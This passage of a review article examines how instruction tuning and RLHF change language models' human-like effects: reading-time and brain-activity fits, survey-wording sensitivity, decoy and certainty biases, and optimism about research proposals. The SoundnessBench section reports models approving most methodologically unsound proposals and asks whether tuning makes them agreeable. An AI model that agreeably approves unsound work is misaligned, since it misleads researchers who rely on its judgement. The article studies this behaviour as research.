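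This suggests that tuning does more than make a model worse at predicting text. But the 34 results come from only seven models, and the significance test treats them as independent. The adjustment also means that a tuned model is compared with a hypothetical base model that predicts text equally badly, not with the one it was made from. Binz and colleagues cite this study as showing that base models predict reading times better than tuned ones, which simplifies what the direct comparisons found.

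Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, tested 25 models against reading times and recordings of brain activity during reading and listening. Instruction tuning did not generally improve the match with reading times, but it made the models' activations better at predicting brain activity, by 6.2% on average. Training a LLaMA 7B model on the same data with the instructions removed also improved the match with brain activity, though by less, so some of the gain came from the extra text rather than from learning to follow instructions.

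### Survey wording

In the survey study by Tjuatja and colleagues, post-training weakened some effects and strengthened others. The Llama 2 base models were more likely than their chat versions to react to changes in the wording of a question. One such change adds "Wouldn't you agree that" to the start of a neutral question. Another replaces "not allowed" with "forbidden", which people respond to differently even though the meaning is the same.

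Removing the middle option from a scale had the opposite result. People who would have chosen the middle tend to move to the mild options on either side, and all three chat models showed this effect more strongly than the base models.

The chat models were more sensitive than their base models to typos and scrambled letters. In 29 cases, these errors produced a significant shift in both the base model and its chat version. The chat model's shift was larger in 23 of those cases, and 81% larger on average. So although the chat models reacted less to wording, they were not steadier in general.

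Tjuatja and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Solar, a version of Llama 2 70B fine-tuned only on instructions, showed no clear difference from its base model. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because Solar's developers also used different data from Meta's.

### Biases that appeared after tuning

The main evidence that post-training can create biases comes from an earlier study by the group that later ran the cross-tuning experiment. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, tested three biases:

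- **Decoy effect.** The model chooses between a cheap product and a better, more expensive one. The treatment adds a third product that is clearly worse than one of the two, which draws people towards the one it resembles.
- **Certainty effect.** The model chooses between two gambles. In the treatment, the gamble with the lower expected value becomes a sure gain, which people prefer.
- **Belief bias.** The model judges whether an argument is valid. The control uses invented words such as "zint", and the treatment uses real things, so the conclusion is believable or unbelievable.

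The score is the share of treatment items on which the model picks the target answer, minus the same share for control items. A positive score means the effect is in the same direction as in humans.

| Bias | GPT-3 DaVinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | T5 (base) | Flan-T5 (tuned) | Mistral 7B (base) | Mistral 7B (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, expensive target | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
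| Decoy, cheaper target | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Certainty | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The base models mostly score near zero and the tuned models mostly well above it. Itzhak and colleagues also tested the differences between models, and most were significant. The difference on valid arguments between DaVinci (0.00) and an intermediate tuned model, text-davinci-002 (0.19), was not significant, although the tuned model's own score was.

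It is much less certain that the base models were doing the task. In the decoy experiment, DaVinci almost always chose the last option. The items covered every order of the options, so a model that always chose the last one would pick the target in half of the control items, which have two options, and a third of the treatment items, which have three. Its score would be 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17, very close to DaVinci's two scores. Always choosing the last option would also give a score of exactly zero for the certainty effect, and giving every argument the same verdict would give exactly zero in the belief test. All the scores in DaVinci's column therefore look like those of a model that ignored the content.

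The other base models also tended to generate more questions instead of answers. Itzhak and colleagues therefore scored base models by the probabilities of the permitted answers, and tuned models by the text they generated. The tuned Mistral model also had a chat template and an instruction to reply only with its choice. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

To help the base models, Itzhak and colleagues added examples of unrelated choices to the prompt, such as one between a white and a black shirt. Most of the base models' bias scores stayed low, which supports the view that tuning created the biases. But the Mistral base model's certainty effect rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned model's score without examples. This base model could therefore show the effect, but the original prompt had not elicited it.

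The low scores that remained would be more convincing with a positive control. The decoy experiment contains one, because a model that compares the products should almost never choose the decoy itself. Even Flan-T5 sometimes failed this check. Without a decoy, it chose the more expensive product nearly every time, and when the decoy cost even more, it sometimes chose the decoy instead. This explains its score of −0.18, since it already chose the target so often that adding a decoy could hardly raise the target's share but could easily lower it.

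The study is good evidence that these tuned models have human-like biases, but it doesn't show whether tuning created the biases or taught the models to answer questions in a way that revealed them. Later cross-tuning results from the same researchers, in which biases depended mostly on the base model, make the second explanation more plausible.

### Optimism about research proposals

Post-training can also leave a behaviour almost unchanged. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether research proposals were methodologically sound. They extracted 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, removed the results, and labelled each proposal using the reviewers' soundness scores. With an ordinary prompt, 12 recent models approved 74% of the unsound proposals on average.

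One explanation is that post-training makes models agreeable. To test this, Ho and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen3.5 35B. They gave each version the ordinary prompt and a strict one, in which they told it to reject a proposal unless the evidence was clear and compelling.

| Prompt | Model | Unsound proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
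| Ordinary | Base | 19.0% | 7.5% | 11.5 |
| Ordinary | Tuned | 19.2% | 7.2% | 12.0 |
| Strict | Base | 98.7% | 96.6% | 2.1 |
| Strict | Tuned | 89.3% | 82.8% | 6.5 |

With the ordinary prompt, the two models behave almost identically. With 458 unsound proposals, the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 5 percentage points if the two estimates are independent. That is small compared with the 81% of unsound proposals that both models approved, so post-training probably did not cause the optimism in this pair.

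The base and tuned models differed under the strict prompt in a way that was not visible under the ordinary one. The strict prompt raised the rejection rate for sound proposals by 89 percentage points in the base model and 76 in the tuned one, or by 5.9 and 4.1 in log-odds. Ho and colleagues suggest that tuning made the model slightly more robust to pressure from the prompt. It is less clear that the tuned model judged the proposals better, because the gap between its rejection rates for unsound and sound proposals was larger than the base model's in percentage points but smaller in log-odds (0.6 against 1.0).

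The base model may also have had some assistant training. The prompt asked for a step-by-step justification and a verdict in a structured format, which a model trained only on ordinary text would probably struggle to produce. Qwen also trained chat markers into a smaller Qwen3.5 base model. The optimism may therefore come from assistant-style text in pretraining.

### What the direction depends on

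Whether post-training weakens or strengthens an effect seems to depend most on the kind of task. Post-training tends to weaken effects that a base model can show just by continuing a text, such as repetition priming. Most effects that appear or grow after tuning can be seen only if the model answers a question, for example by choosing a gamble or replying to a user who objects. This pattern could be partly an artefact, because base models are most likely to fail the tasks that require an answer. The survey study doesn't fit the pattern neatly, since all of its effects involved answering questions and post-training weakened some of them.

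The age of the models also matters. Itzhak and colleagues tested models from 2023 and earlier, when post-training mostly taught models to follow instructions and please human raters. Developers have since added long rounds of reinforcement learning that reward correct answers, which could remove biases that earlier tuning had strengthened. The growing gap in the Qwen series suggests that results for older models do not reliably predict how newer ones behave.

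The result can also depend on the measure. In the reading studies, the same kinds of model gave different results when compared with reading times than when compared with brain activity. Earlier comparisons are therefore more useful for estimating how plausible suppression is in a new experiment if they used a similar task, recent models and the same type of score.

Post-training seldom reduces an effect to near zero, even when it weakens it. The priming study and the survey test of option order together include ten matched pairs in which the base model showed the effect. After tuning, the effect was weaker in five models, reversed in four, and close to zero only in Llama 2 70B. Ten pairs from two experiments are far too few to estimate a general rate, but they suggest that when a small study of a tuned model finds no effect, the effect is at least as likely to have become too weak for the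 study to detect as to have disappeared.

### Which comparisons reach print

Published comparisons probably overrepresent the effects that post-training changes, because a paper is easier to publish when its main finding is a change. Ho and colleagues found an effect that did not change, but they reported the comparison in an appendix, as a check on a result about something else. Other unchanged effects may be just as hard to find or may never have been written up, which would make post-training look more influential than it is.

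Researchers also tend to choose famous effects and to test the same few model families, such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral.

Almost all the evidence comes from open models with at most about 70 billion parameters. Binz and colleagues could not test larger base models from the latest Qwen generations because Alibaba has not released any. Itzhak and colleagues found strong biases in GPT-4, but without its base model they could not say whether tuning had produced them. The largest commercial models go through the most extensive post-training, so these results are least reliable as a guide to them.
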